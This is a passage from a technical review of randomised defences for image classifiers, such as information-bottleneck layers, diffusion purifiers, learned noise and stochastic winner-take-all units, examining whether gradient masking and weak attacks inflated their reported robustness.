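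Stronger attacks have shown that part of the residual was masking. Against Liu and colleagues' purifier, 20 steps of PGD with one draw per step left a robust accuracy of 60.25%. Ten draws per step lowered it to 47.27%, and 200 steps with 20 draws per step lowered it to 41.02%. None of these attackers knew the noise, so at least 19 of the original 60 points were due to weak attacks. The remaining gap of about 24 points between 41.02% and the 16.80% for known noise could be protection, masking or both. Liu and Wei's residual is larger, but their EOT attack left a higher robust accuracy than the other evaluators' attacks did, so more of that residual may be masking.

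A very random defence can also have almost no residual. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier that applies 1,500 small noisy steps to each image. Its designers had used approximate gradients to measure its robust accuracy and reported 54.9%. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother units so that exact gradients would be informative. Although the noise was as secret as in the other defences, PGD with EOT reduced this version's robust accuracy to 8.4%.

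None of these studies ran a fixed-noise test on a VIB or LWTA classifier, though it would be easy. An evaluator would fix the Gaussian or Gumbel noise, attack the resulting deterministic network, and test it with the same noise. For LWTA, the attack would also need a gradient that accounts for changes in which units win.

### Several tries, or several draws per answer

Even real protection may not last if the attacker can retry. An altered image that fools the classifier on 20% of draws has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten independent draws.

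An evaluator cannot tell from robust accuracy on single draws how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. A score of 80% could mean that the network misclassifies every altered image on 20% of draws, so only 11% of the images would be classified correctly on all of ten tries. It could also mean that the network always misclassifies a fifth of the images and never the rest, so 80% would still be classified correctly on all ten. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to test each altered image many times.

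Retries can cause errors even without an attack. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified 89.0% of unaltered images correctly with one draw per answer and 93.3% when they averaged 50 draws. So the single-draw classifier will misclassify some ordinary images that the averaged classifier gets right, if a user submits them often enough.

The defender can make retries less effective by using more draws per answer. If an altered image is misclassified on 20% of draws and the classifier takes a majority vote over 51 draws, the vote is wrong about once in a million times, so ten tries hardly help the attacker. The number of draws per answer therefore matters a great deal against an attacker who retries, even where it makes no difference to accuracy on a single try.

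Voting over many draws hurts the defender when most draws are wrong. If the network classifies an image correctly on 60% of draws, a majority vote over 51 draws is correct about 93% of the time, but if it does so on only 40%, the vote is correct about 7% of the time. Du and colleagues observed the same effect when they averaged class scores instead of voting. The table shows accuracy on the same altered images with 1 and with 50 draws per answer. In the first and third rows, the change is limited to 8/255 per pixel, and in the others its total length is limited to 0.5.

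| Purifier and limit | 1 draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, per pixel | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure, total length | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Smaller purifier, per pixel | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Smaller purifier, total length | 64.7% | 68.2% |

Averaging lowered accuracy under the stronger attack and raised it under the weaker one. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images in all four cases, so that improvement can't explain why the two attacks gave opposite results. Däubener and Fischer's claim that the number of draws per answer doesn't affect robustness therefore doesn't hold for these purifiers, at least on these 510 images. Their argument is about the attacker's average progress, but accuracy also depends on how many altered images lie on each side of the boundary and how much the answers vary around it.

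Fixing the draws in advance also stops retries, as Lucas and colleagues showed for randomised smoothing. But an attacker who learns a purifier's fixed draws is in the same position as the attacker who reduced robust accuracy to 16.80%.

### Scoring an attack over draws

An evaluator who trusts a single wrong answer from a random classifier can overestimate or underestimate its robustness. The "rand" version of AutoAttack accepts an altered image after one wrong answer, which can make robust accuracy look too high. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with diffusion purifiers.

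Their repair tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. The table compares the results with PGD using 20 steps and ten draws per step. The last purifier adds noise only at the start.

| Purifier | AutoAttack | Repaired AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Smaller purifier | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Noise at the start only | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

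The repair lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The repaired suite did about as well as PGD on the first purifier and better on the other two. But on the smaller purifier it took nearly 25 hours, about five times as long as PGD.

An evaluator makes the opposite mistake by recording a success as soon as the classifier gives one wrong answer during the attack. Suppose the classifier labels an altered image correctly on 95% of draws, and the attacker checks it once after each of 100 steps. Even if the steps don't lower that accuracy, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 99.4%. The evaluator would probably record a successful attack, although a user who submitted the image once would have a 95% chance of getting the right answer.

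Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the altered images and later scoring each one on up to 50 fresh draws. This scoring takes little compute because it requires no gradients. For the purifier with 1,500 noisy steps, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

Du and colleagues applied the same scoring to DiffAttack, an earlier attack whose designers had reported that it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. On fresh draws, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per answer and 61.57% with 50. Some of the difference from the reported figure may come from the test images, since Du and colleagues reran the attack on their own sample. For their own attack, robust accuracy fell from 45.69% with one draw to 42.75% with 50, so most of its successes did not depend on lucky draws.

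An evaluator who tests each candidate several times and keeps the most successful one can still overestimate the attack. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates, and the network classifies each correctly on 80% of draws. If the evaluator tests each candidate 20 times, the network will probably appear to be right only about 55% of the time on the most successful one. The evaluator must test that candidate again on new draws to get an unbiased estimate.

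Single draws also make results hard to repeat. Du and colleagues evaluated DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per answer, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 draws, the same three trials gave 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

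## Do classifiers with Gaussian latent activations withstand strong attacks?

The claim that a Gaussian latent layer protects a classifier dates from 2016, when Alemi and colleagues tested VIB against FGSM and an attack designed by Carlini and Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed distance limit and searches over many steps for the smallest change, by Euclidean distance, that makes the classifier wrong. On the first 1,000 MNIST test digits, an ordinary network classified none correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack and between 1% and 5% correctly under FGSM with ε between 0.35 and 0.5. VIB networks did much better under both attacks over a broad range of β.

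The evidence on ImageNet was weaker. Alemi and colleagues put a VIB classifier on top of the features from an already trained network and tried to make it label 30 photographs "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on 17, whereas it always succeeded against the ordinary networks. It also needed changes about seven times as large as it did against a comparable network without the bottleneck. But the attack gave all 30 photographs a wrong label, so an attacker who only wanted an error would have succeeded every time.

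The MNIST results don't fit well with the idea that noise in the layer blocks small changes, because they were much the same in mean mode, which doesn't use sampling. Networks trained with β close to zero also resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack surprisingly well, although their noise had almost vanished. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's decision function being approximately quadratic rather than linear. Gradient masking could produce the same result, and nobody had checked for it.

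### A centre for each class

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) is a later version of the same idea. It penalises only the information that the activations carry about the image beyond its label, whereas VIB also penalises the information that identifies the class. To do this, CEB compares the distribution of each image's activations with a separate distribution for its class, instead of the single one that VIB uses for every image.

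*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) learned both a mean and a variance for each class. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, simplified the design by fixing every variance at one. Their encoder outputs only the means *f*(*x*), and the layer adds standard Gaussian noise to them. If μ<sub>*y*</sub> is the learned centre of class *y*, the loss on one image is, on average over the noise,

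$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(y|z)\big]+\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2.$$

The parameter ρ (rho) sets the strength of the bottleneck. The weight on the penalty is 1 when ρ is 0, about 0.05 when ρ is 3, and close to zero when ρ is large.

Suppose a single activation has a mean of 2 for a typical cat image. The VIB penalty on that mean is 2, even if the mean is necessary for telling cats from trucks. If 2 is also the learned centre for cats, the CEB penalty is zero, and a cat image with a mean of 3 has a penalty of 0.5. Training with CEB therefore pulls the images of each class together without pulling the classes towards each other.

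It also lets the network make the noise harmless by moving the class centres apart. If the centres for cats and trucks are 4 apart, standard noise carries a typical cat past the midpoint about 2% of the time. If they are 20 apart, it practically never does. The CEB penalty is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how far each image is from its own centre. In VIB, means of 10 and −10 would each add 50 units to the penalty.

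Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of ρ, though only those with ρ of at least 1 learned anything. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. Many of the CEB networks were more accurate than an adversarially trained network at 8/255, the attack that network had been trained against. When the attack instead limited the total length of the change, CEB networks kept over 80% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 45.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 93.9% and 95.1% for the CEB networks and the ordinary baseline, and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. If these results were right, CEB gave better protection than adversarial training without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

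The same experiments gave reasons to doubt this robustness. The undefended baseline kept 66% accuracy under the length-limited attack, 20 points more than the adversarially trained network. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training fails to carry over to attacks not used in training, but a weak attack would explain the result just as well. The robustness also depended on removing batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations during training. With it, CEB networks rarely kept more than 10% accuracy at 8/255.

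The PGD steps were also small. Each one moved a pixel by 4ε/3 divided by the number of steps, which is 0.53/255 for a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255. A pixel needed 15 steps in the same direction to reach the edge of its permitted range. If the first six steps went in the wrong direction, the pixel could end at most 4.3/255 from its original value in the right direction.

### Stronger attacks

Korshunova and colleagues, who included Alemi, re-evaluated both designs in 2021. For MNIST, they rebuilt the original VIB network, trained ten copies for each value of β, and tested each copy in mean mode and with 12 draws per answer. Under FGSM, the VIB networks were again far more accurate than the ordinary baseline.

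The VIB networks' accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.5 can't be a correct measure of robustness, because it was above 10%. At that ε, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. A classifier can do no better than guess on identical images, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten digits. FGSM therefore missed a more effective attack that requires no knowledge of the network.

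Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps at an ε of 0.2 and restarted it from different random points. As they added restarts, the VIB networks' accuracy fell to zero. At an ε of 0.1, enough restarts made VIB networks less accurate than the ordinary baseline. The starting point matters a great deal on a VIB network, unlike on the networks Mądry and colleagues had tested, so an evaluator who tries only one can badly overestimate the network's robustness. For example, if a single run has a 10% chance of breaking an image, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 independent runs will.

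For CIFAR-10 they put the bottleneck on top of a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one Fischer and Alemi had used, and trained ten copies for each setting. The results under PGD with 20 larger steps and a single start were again odd, because some of the ordinary networks, which had no defence, beat the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. More restarts lowered the accuracy of the CEB networks considerably.

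The final test combined three attacks. Two were versions of PGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts. One used the usual loss and the other a loss based on differences between logits. The third attack, MultiTargeted, took 200 steps with ten restarts and used the gap between logits as its loss. The ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 0%, so the earlier PGD test had overstated the robustness of some of them by more than 45 points. Accuracy varied widely between CEB networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the best of them kept 15.8%.

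Nobody in this study attacked Fischer and Alemi's own networks, so that figure is not a corrected score for them, but it does make their comparison with adversarial training hard to believe. Korshunova and colleagues were more cautious about whether CEB helps at all. Some CEB networks did significantly better than the undefended baseline under the strongest attack, and the team could not explain why others didn't. They suspected difficulties in training, but also thought that unreliable gradients might still be hampering the attack on some copies, in which case even 15.8% is too high.

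### Flat losses and noisy gradients

To see what had gone wrong with PGD, Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss of their best CEB network around several test images. The loss was largely flat, whereas an adversarially trained network's loss usually slopes smoothly around an image. A flat loss gives PGD no direction to follow, but a random restart might land somewhere with a useful slope. They also describe the loss surfaces as highly non-smooth, which would be consistent with flat regions that end in steep edges.

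Averaging gradients over draws, as EOT does, reduces sampling noise but can't recover a useful gradient if no draw has one. An evaluator who relied on EOT alone would therefore miss gradient masking caused by flatness.

Fischer and Alemi removed the noise at test time and used only the means, so their robust CEB networks were deterministic and sampling could not have hidden anything in their results. Neither EOT nor a fixed-noise test would have changed those results. Restarting the attack and changing its loss did expose the problem. The grey-image check takes even less computation, although it needs an ε of at least 0.5.

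The training objective may cause this flatness. CEB doesn't penalise the distance between class centres, however large, so a network can become extremely confident, and the usual loss has almost no slope at that level of confidence. Korshunova and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They point out that the bottleneck objectives never penalise errors on altered images, so training can put the boundary between two classes very close to an image. Based on their plots, they think CEB networks might be robust to much smaller changes than 8/255.

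### Does the bottleneck discard the right information?

The case for a bottleneck assumes that attackers exploit fragile details of the image and that compression removes them. Korshunova and colleagues built a small problem to test this, in which each example has two features and a label of 1 or −1. The first feature is between 0 and 10 for label 1 and between −10 and 0 for label −1, so its sign always gives the label. The second is between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label only 90% of the time.

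An ideal bottleneck would pass on one bit, the sign of the first feature, and ignore the second feature. An attacker who could shift the second feature by 1 would then achieve nothing. But the VIB classifier they trained used both features, and this trivial attack worked on it. They list several possible causes, including the approximations in the objective and the conflict between its two terms, but don't settle on an explanation. The noise might also contribute, because it blurs the difference between first-feature values of 0.1 and −0.1, which makes the second feature useful evidence for such examples.

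VIB did better on a second problem, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and 100 others are only weakly related to it. Each weak feature has an average of 0.3 for one label and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.6 towards the other label flips their averages and makes the sum wrong almost every time. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier on this problem, though somewhat less accurate on unattacked inputs. It was more robust only when it sampled its activations, and the advantage disappeared in mean mode. This is one of the few hints that sampling itself can help, and Korshunova and colleagues found the result odd. They also note doubts about whether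 the problem resembles real images.

Researchers similarly disagree about how to protect variational autoencoders. An attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes the decoder reconstruct a visibly different image, such as an object from another class. According to Korshunova and colleagues, Camuto and colleagues (2021) showed that autoencoders with a larger weight β on the KL term resist such attacks better. Kuzina and colleagues (2021) challenged this using other measures of success. Cemgil and colleagues (2020) argued that raising β cannot be enough, because the objective controls the encoder only on inputs like the training data, and an attacker will use others. They recommend forcing the encoder to be smooth as well. Their argument, if correct, applies equally to VIB classifiers, whose objective has the same gap.

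Some later work repeats the original claim despite the re-evaluation. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, reported that VIB, CEB and their own variant, which also discourages overconfident answers, significantly improve robustness. On ImageNet they trained the bottleneck on top of a frozen ordinary network and used FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the same two attacks as in 2016. Those tests do not address the weaknesses that restarts and logit-based losses had exposed four years earlier. Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, had instead accepted that VIB networks do not withstand PGD and added adversarial training.

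### Noise that the network learns for itself

Another group of defences builds on adversarial training or on the Gaussian layer from VIB, and makes the amount of noise trainable. Parametric noise injection (PNI), the earliest of the four discussed here, adds Gaussian noise to the activations or weights of each layer and learns a single number for its strength.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, observed that PNI's noise tends to shrink towards zero during training, for the same reason that it does in VIB without a penalty. They gave every activation its own noise level θ and added a term to the loss that rewards larger values:

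$$-\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau},$$

where γ is a constant and τ here grows slowly with each pass through the training data. The slope of the square root is steepest near zero, so the term pushes ten times harder on a noise level of 0.01 than on a level of 1. As τ grows, the push weakens and the noise settles. Training alternates between the network's weights and its noise levels, and uses PGD examples throughout. The learned noise levels are the same for every image.

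On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Jeddi and colleagues reported an accuracy of 56.1% for Learn2Perturb under seven steps of PGD, compared with 49.4% for PNI and 43.9% for adversarial training alone. When they averaged the gradients over 80 draws per step, accuracy fell to 53.3% for Learn2Perturb and 48.7% for PNI. Because these drops were small, they concluded that neither defence suffers from gradient masking.

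The Carlini–Wagner attack in their experiments appears weak for a different reason. It looks for the smallest change that succeeds, so the image ends up barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and fresh noise can easily move it back. An attacker can prevent this by requiring the wrong class to lead by a set margin in logits. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different margins.

| Required lead | Adversarial training alone | PNI | Learn2Perturb |
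|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.9% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 34.0% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.8% | 34.8% |

PNI looks like an excellent defence against changes of any length when the required lead is zero, but it has almost no effect when the lead is 5. Learn2Perturb withstands larger leads than PNI, perhaps because its noise is larger, though its accuracy was still dropping quickly at the largest lead Jeddi and colleagues tried.

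Two later designs are the Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Network (SE-SNN) and weight-covariance alignment (WCA). SE-SNN follows VIB in adding noise only to the second-to-last layer, with a learned level for each activation. WCA also learns correlations between the noise in different activations. It keeps the noise from vanishing with a term derived from a theoretical bound on errors under attack, whereas the other three defences use terms chosen by rule of thumb.

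Eustratiadis and colleagues, who had designed WCA, retrained all four and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. They then repeated the attacks with smoothing, which uses noisy copies of each image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on Imagenette with a larger network.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps, smoothed | Imagenette, 100 steps | Imagenette, 100 steps, smoothed |
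|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% | 42.4% | 23.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 50.3% | 35.6% |

The ten-step results for PNI and Learn2Perturb are almost identical to those Jeddi and colleagues had published, but the 100-step results differ. Learn2Perturb lost 36 points only because the attack ran longer. Averaging 80 draws in a seven-step attack could not have revealed this, because averaging made each step more accurate but did not make the attack longer.

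In a separate ten-step test, averaging over draws alone also lowered PNI's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was 50.6% with one draw and one copy of the image, 49.1% with 16 draws, and 48.7% with 16 copies. It fell to 34.8% with 16 copies and 16 draws for each.

A deterministic network can have an uneven loss surface, just as it can have a flat one. Eustratiadis and colleagues also attacked a deterministic defence that alters each input with an extra layer in front of the classifier. Smoothing lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.6% to 25.9% in the 100-step attack.

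The contribution of the learned noise is less clear. Under a 100-step attack, Learn2Perturb's accuracy was far below the 43.9% that Jeddi and colleagues had measured for adversarial training alone, although they used only a seven-step attack. Either the noise undermined the adversarial training, or the retrained networks were weaker than the originals. Eustratiadis and colleagues warn that their retrained versions may not match the published scores exactly, and they did not include an adversarially trained network without noise, which would have settled the question. WCA did best in the comparison, but its own designers ran the comparison, and smoothing still lowered WCA's accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10.

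### Noise in the shape of an attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compute the noise directly from the network's activations. Like the designers of LWTA layers, they were inspired by the variability of neurons in the brain. They first train an ordinary network and record how an attack changes the activations of one layer. They then add Gaussian noise to that layer, with the most variance in the directions that the attack changed most, and retrain only the later layers on unaltered images. The later layers should learn to ignore those directions.

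Suppose an attack moves one activation a lot and another very little. If the noise variance averages 2 per activation, unstructured noise would give each activation that variance, while shaped noise might give 3.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The second would then stay almost intact, so it could still help tell the classes apart. The full method also copies the correlations between activations, which would tilt the cloud of noise in this example.

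The table shows accuracy on FashionMNIST with an ε of 0.16 and the same average variance in each of the noisy networks.

| Attack | Full covariance | Separate variances only | Equal variances | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The shape of the noise matters here, especially against AutoPGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes. That shape doesn't have to come from the same attack, or from any attack; Preble and colleagues also derived it from the network's response to images with ordinary Gaussian noise added. Against a stronger AutoPGD attack, with ε at 0.18, those networks kept 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for networks whose noise was shaped by AutoPGD itself.

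These numbers probably overstate the protection. Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over draws, so their attacks may have followed the gradient of a single draw at each step. Some of the gain also seems to come from noisy gradients, since larger noise helped against the gradient-based attacks but did not reliably help against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. For example, raising the average variance from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy under AutoPGD from 45% to 55% at an ε of 0.1. Larger noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

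Even with these attacks, adversarial training did better. Under PGD with an ε of 0.1, the adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy and the one with shaped noise kept 57%. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept for how noise in the brain might be useful, and acknowledge that standard adversarial training protects a network better.

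## Do classifiers that sample winning units withstand strong attacks?

Korshunova and colleagues re-evaluated VIB and CEB networks, but nobody seems to have done the same for LWTA networks. Nearly all the evidence on their robustness comes from the two 2021 papers by Panousis and colleagues, who reported much higher accuracy under attack than the learned-noise defences achieved.

### Without adversarial training

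For their earlier paper, Panousis and colleagues borrowed the networks, attacks and settings of a 2019 study by Verma and Swami. They replaced the networks' ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, with LWTA blocks of two units. They trained the networks without adversarial examples. Their PGD attack took 500 steps on MNIST, with ε at 0.3, and 200 steps on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.031. The table shows accuracy for one of the network designs. In some versions, the connections between units also switch on and off at random.

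| Network | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.2% | 8.2% | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| Strongest unit always wins | 99.3% | 30.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Strongest unit wins, random connections | 99.4% | 89.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Sampled winner | 99.2% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 80.4% |
| Sampled winner, random connections | 99.2% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 81.4% |

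Sampling the winners raised accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 7.0% to 80.4%, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 60 times as many parameters, reached 47.0%, according to the paper.

On MNIST, most of the gain depends on randomness, since accuracy under PGD was only 30.2% when the strongest unit always won. But the randomness can be in the connections instead of the choice of winner. Networks with random connections reached 89.0% even though the strongest unit always won. Either kind of noise may make a network learn features that are harder to disturb, or it may spoil the attack's gradients.

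The second possibility is serious because the attack settings came from a study of deterministic networks, and the earlier paper doesn't mention averaging gradients over draws. Taking 200 steps partly makes up for not averaging, but only if the gradient from each draw is correct on average.

The paper's other attacks add little evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network with sampled winners kept 82.0% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack only narrowly fools a network, so a fresh random draw can easily undo its successes, as happened with parametric noise injection. Under the "blind-spot" attack, which multiplies every pixel value by 0.8 before running Carlini–Wagner, accuracy was 87.0%, slightly higher than on unaltered images. Nearly all the scores for these two attacks are whole percentages, so they may come from only about 100 images.

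Panousis and colleagues also tried adversarial training with FGSM examples. It raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 7.0% to 20.0% for the ReLU network, but only from 80.4% to 81.2% for the network with sampled winners. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with 20 steps instead of 200, so even that small improvement may not be real.

### With adversarial training

In their later paper, Panousis and colleagues trained WideResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network that comes in several widths, on PGD examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. The ReLU figures come from an earlier study that trained the same networks in the same way. The two "averaged" columns show accuracy under AutoPGD with 20 gradients averaged at every step. The first column uses the usual loss, and the second uses the loss based on differences between logits.

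| Width | Unaltered, ReLU | Unaltered, LWTA | PGD, ReLU | PGD, LWTA | AutoAttack, LWTA | Averaged, usual loss, LWTA | Averaged, logit loss, LWTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04% | 87.00% | 49.24% | 81.87% | 74.71% | 79.67% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 91.88% | 54.36% | 83.40% | 81.22% | 81.67% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 92.26% | 55.78% | 84.30% | 82.60% | 82.55% | 79.00% |

The widest LWTA network, WideResNet-34-10, beat its ReLU counterpart by 28.5 points under PGD and by nearly 7 points on unaltered images. Panousis and colleagues ran AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking. But the standard version of AutoAttack assumes a deterministic network, and two of its accuracy figures here are clearly too high. At widths 5 and 10, the averaged attack with the logit loss reduced accuracy further than all four AutoAttack attacks together, even though AutoAttack includes an unaveraged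 version of the same attack.

The widest network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 79.00%, not 82.60%. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, so the 79.00% would already exclude the images that either averaged attack broke. If Panousis and colleagues ran the two attacks separately, accuracy against both combined could be as low as about 69%. AutoAttack also accepts an altered image after a single wrong answer, which may have made these figures too high.

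Panousis and colleagues call the decrease from averaging negligible and take it as support for their defence. Jeddi and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a small decrease on Learn2Perturb. Learn2Perturb then lost 36 points when Eustratiadis and colleagues ran a longer attack.

The LWTA network's high accuracy on unaltered images may be a sign that its adversarial training was weak. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy because the network also has to fit difficult altered images. If random winners weaken PGD during training too, the altered images are hardly harder than ordinary ones, and the network can stay accurate on unaltered images without learning to withstand strong attacks. The LWTA network gets 92.26% on unaltered images, which is closer to the 94.78% of an ordinary WideResNet with no defence than to the ReLU network's 85.41%. However, some deterministic networks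 with more training data have achieved high accuracy on both kinds of image, so the LWTA result is only a reason to examine the training examples. An evaluator could test how often the PGD examples from LWTA training fool an independently trained network.

### Do changing subnetworks obstruct the attacker?

Panousis and colleagues attribute the robustness to images taking different paths through the network. Each draw activates different winners, and so a different subnetwork, which they say obstructs an attacker who has prepared for another one.

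The subnetworks can't differ much in their answers to ordinary images, because the widest network is right 92.26% of the time with a single draw. Unpredictability would have to come from gradients that vary a lot between draws while the answers stay the same. That is possible, but averaging the gradients over several draws should then help the attacker. If the gradient's total variance were ten times the squared length of its mean, going from one draw to 20 would raise the attacker's progress per step from 30% to 82% of what unlimited draws allow, by the approximation used earlier for linear classifiers. Yet averaging lowered the widest network's accuracy by only a few points.

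One explanation is that the gradients vary little between draws, so unpredictability protects the network less than Panousis and colleagues think. The gradients might instead vary so much that 20 draws are far too few, or they might be wrong on average, in which case no number of draws would be enough. The approximation covers a single step and can't show which explanation is right. Attacks with 100 and 1,000 draws would help distinguish these explanations, as would the cosine similarity between gradients from independent draws, but neither paper reports these results.

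The earlier paper offers more direct evidence by plotting the ten logits during a PGD attack on one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. In the ReLU network, the logits changed steadily and ended far from where they began. In the LWTA network, they fluctuated from step to step but changed little overall, especially the correct class's logit. In the *Supplementary Material*, Panousis, Alexos and colleagues show similar plots for three more images from each dataset.

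They conclude that the attacker is "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information". That is close to the definition of gradient masking. The plots show that PGD failed on these images, but a better attack might have found an adversarial example within the same distance. Some of the fluctuation would occur without an attack, since the network samples again on each run. Plotting the logits for repeated runs on the unaltered image would show how much of it does.

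Panousis and colleagues also measured margins, the distances from test images to the classifier's decision boundary. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves the image to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the class changes. They restricted the changes to one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad gradations of brightness to fine texture. On MNIST, LWTA networks had much larger margins than ReLU networks at low and middle frequencies, where ReLU networks were most fragile. On CIFAR-10, LWTA networks had larger margins at all frequencies.

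These margin measurements depend on the same gradients as PGD. If the gradient points the wrong way, DeepFool moves the image without reaching the boundary, and the next step adds to the total distance, so the measured margin can be much larger than the true one. Random draws can also make the measured margin too small, because DeepFool may stop early on an unlucky draw. A robust network would have large margins, but measuring large margins this way doesn't independently confirm the PGD results.

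The last part of the explanation concerns the average winning probabilities. PGD changed them in a layer with blocks of four but not in one with blocks of two, and Panousis and colleagues say this explains why the networks with larger blocks perform poorly. Their accuracy figures don't support that. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the accuracy of the network with blocks of two from 87.2% to 82.6%, and that of the network with blocks of four from 51.0% to 46.0%. The second network was already much worse on unaltered images, and its accuracy fell by about the same number of points under attack. Stable winning patterns therefore don't seem necessary for a network to withstand PGD.

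### Which gradient did the attacks follow?

Neither paper explains how its attacks computed gradients through the sampled winners. If the attacks used hard draws and ordinary automatic differentiation, they missed the part of the gradient that comes from the units' probabilities of winning. This error would have been easy to overlook, because the attacks would still have received a non-zero gradient through the winning units' responses. If the attacks used relaxed draws only for the gradient, they included an approximation of the missing part, and the high accuracy is stronger evidence of robustness. If the network also used relaxed draws to make its predictions, the reported accuracies are for a different classifier from the one the papers describe.

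The released code should settle this. Panousis and colleagues archived a PyTorch implementation with the later paper. The repository for a precursor of the earlier paper, *LWTA SBP Adversarial Robustness DNN*, has separate files for the attacks and the winner-sampling layers. An evaluator should check what the sampling layer does during an attack, and whether changing the winning probabilities changes the gradient.

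The averaged attacks in the later paper are good evidence only if their gradients passed through the winning probabilities, because averaging 20 gradients wouldn't have restored a part missing from each of them.

### Higher than the best deterministic network

RobustBench lists 99 CIFAR-10 networks tested against changes of up to 8/255. As of April 2026, the best had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It is a WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. In 2021, Panousis and colleagues reported 82.60% for a much smaller network trained without extra data, and even their lower figure of 79.00% would beat the best entry by more than five points. The earlier paper's network had fewer than 800,000 parameters and reached 81.4% under PGD without adversarial training.

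RobustBench lists no stochastic LWTA networks because it excludes models with randomness. *Adversarial Defense on CIFAR-10*, a community-built ranking on Papers With Code 2, ranks the two wider LWTA networks first and second, with the same figures as the paper. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) also repeats those figures, but it presents the networks as its authors' own, so it isn't an independent check. Some later LWTA research moved to other problems, such as learning new tasks quickly in *Stochastic Deep Networks with Linear Competing Units for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*.

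The defence on RobustBench most similar to LWTA is k-winners-take-all, a deterministic method that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. One network with this defence had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, which one restart of AutoPGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered to 7.40%. Another, which also used adversarial training, had only 0.16% accuracy under an adaptive attack. These results don't carry over to LWTA networks, which choose winners differently. But in k-winners-take-all, a small change to the image can abruptly switch which units are active, and this seems to have hindered gradient-based attacks even without randomness. LWTA networks have both these switches and randomness, so removing the randomness might not remove all of the gradient masking.

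### Tests that would decide the matter

One would expect gradient masking to produce high robustness without adversarial training, a large gap between random and deterministic winners, and erratic logits, but a robust random network could produce them too. Neither paper reports tests that can distinguish the two explanations.

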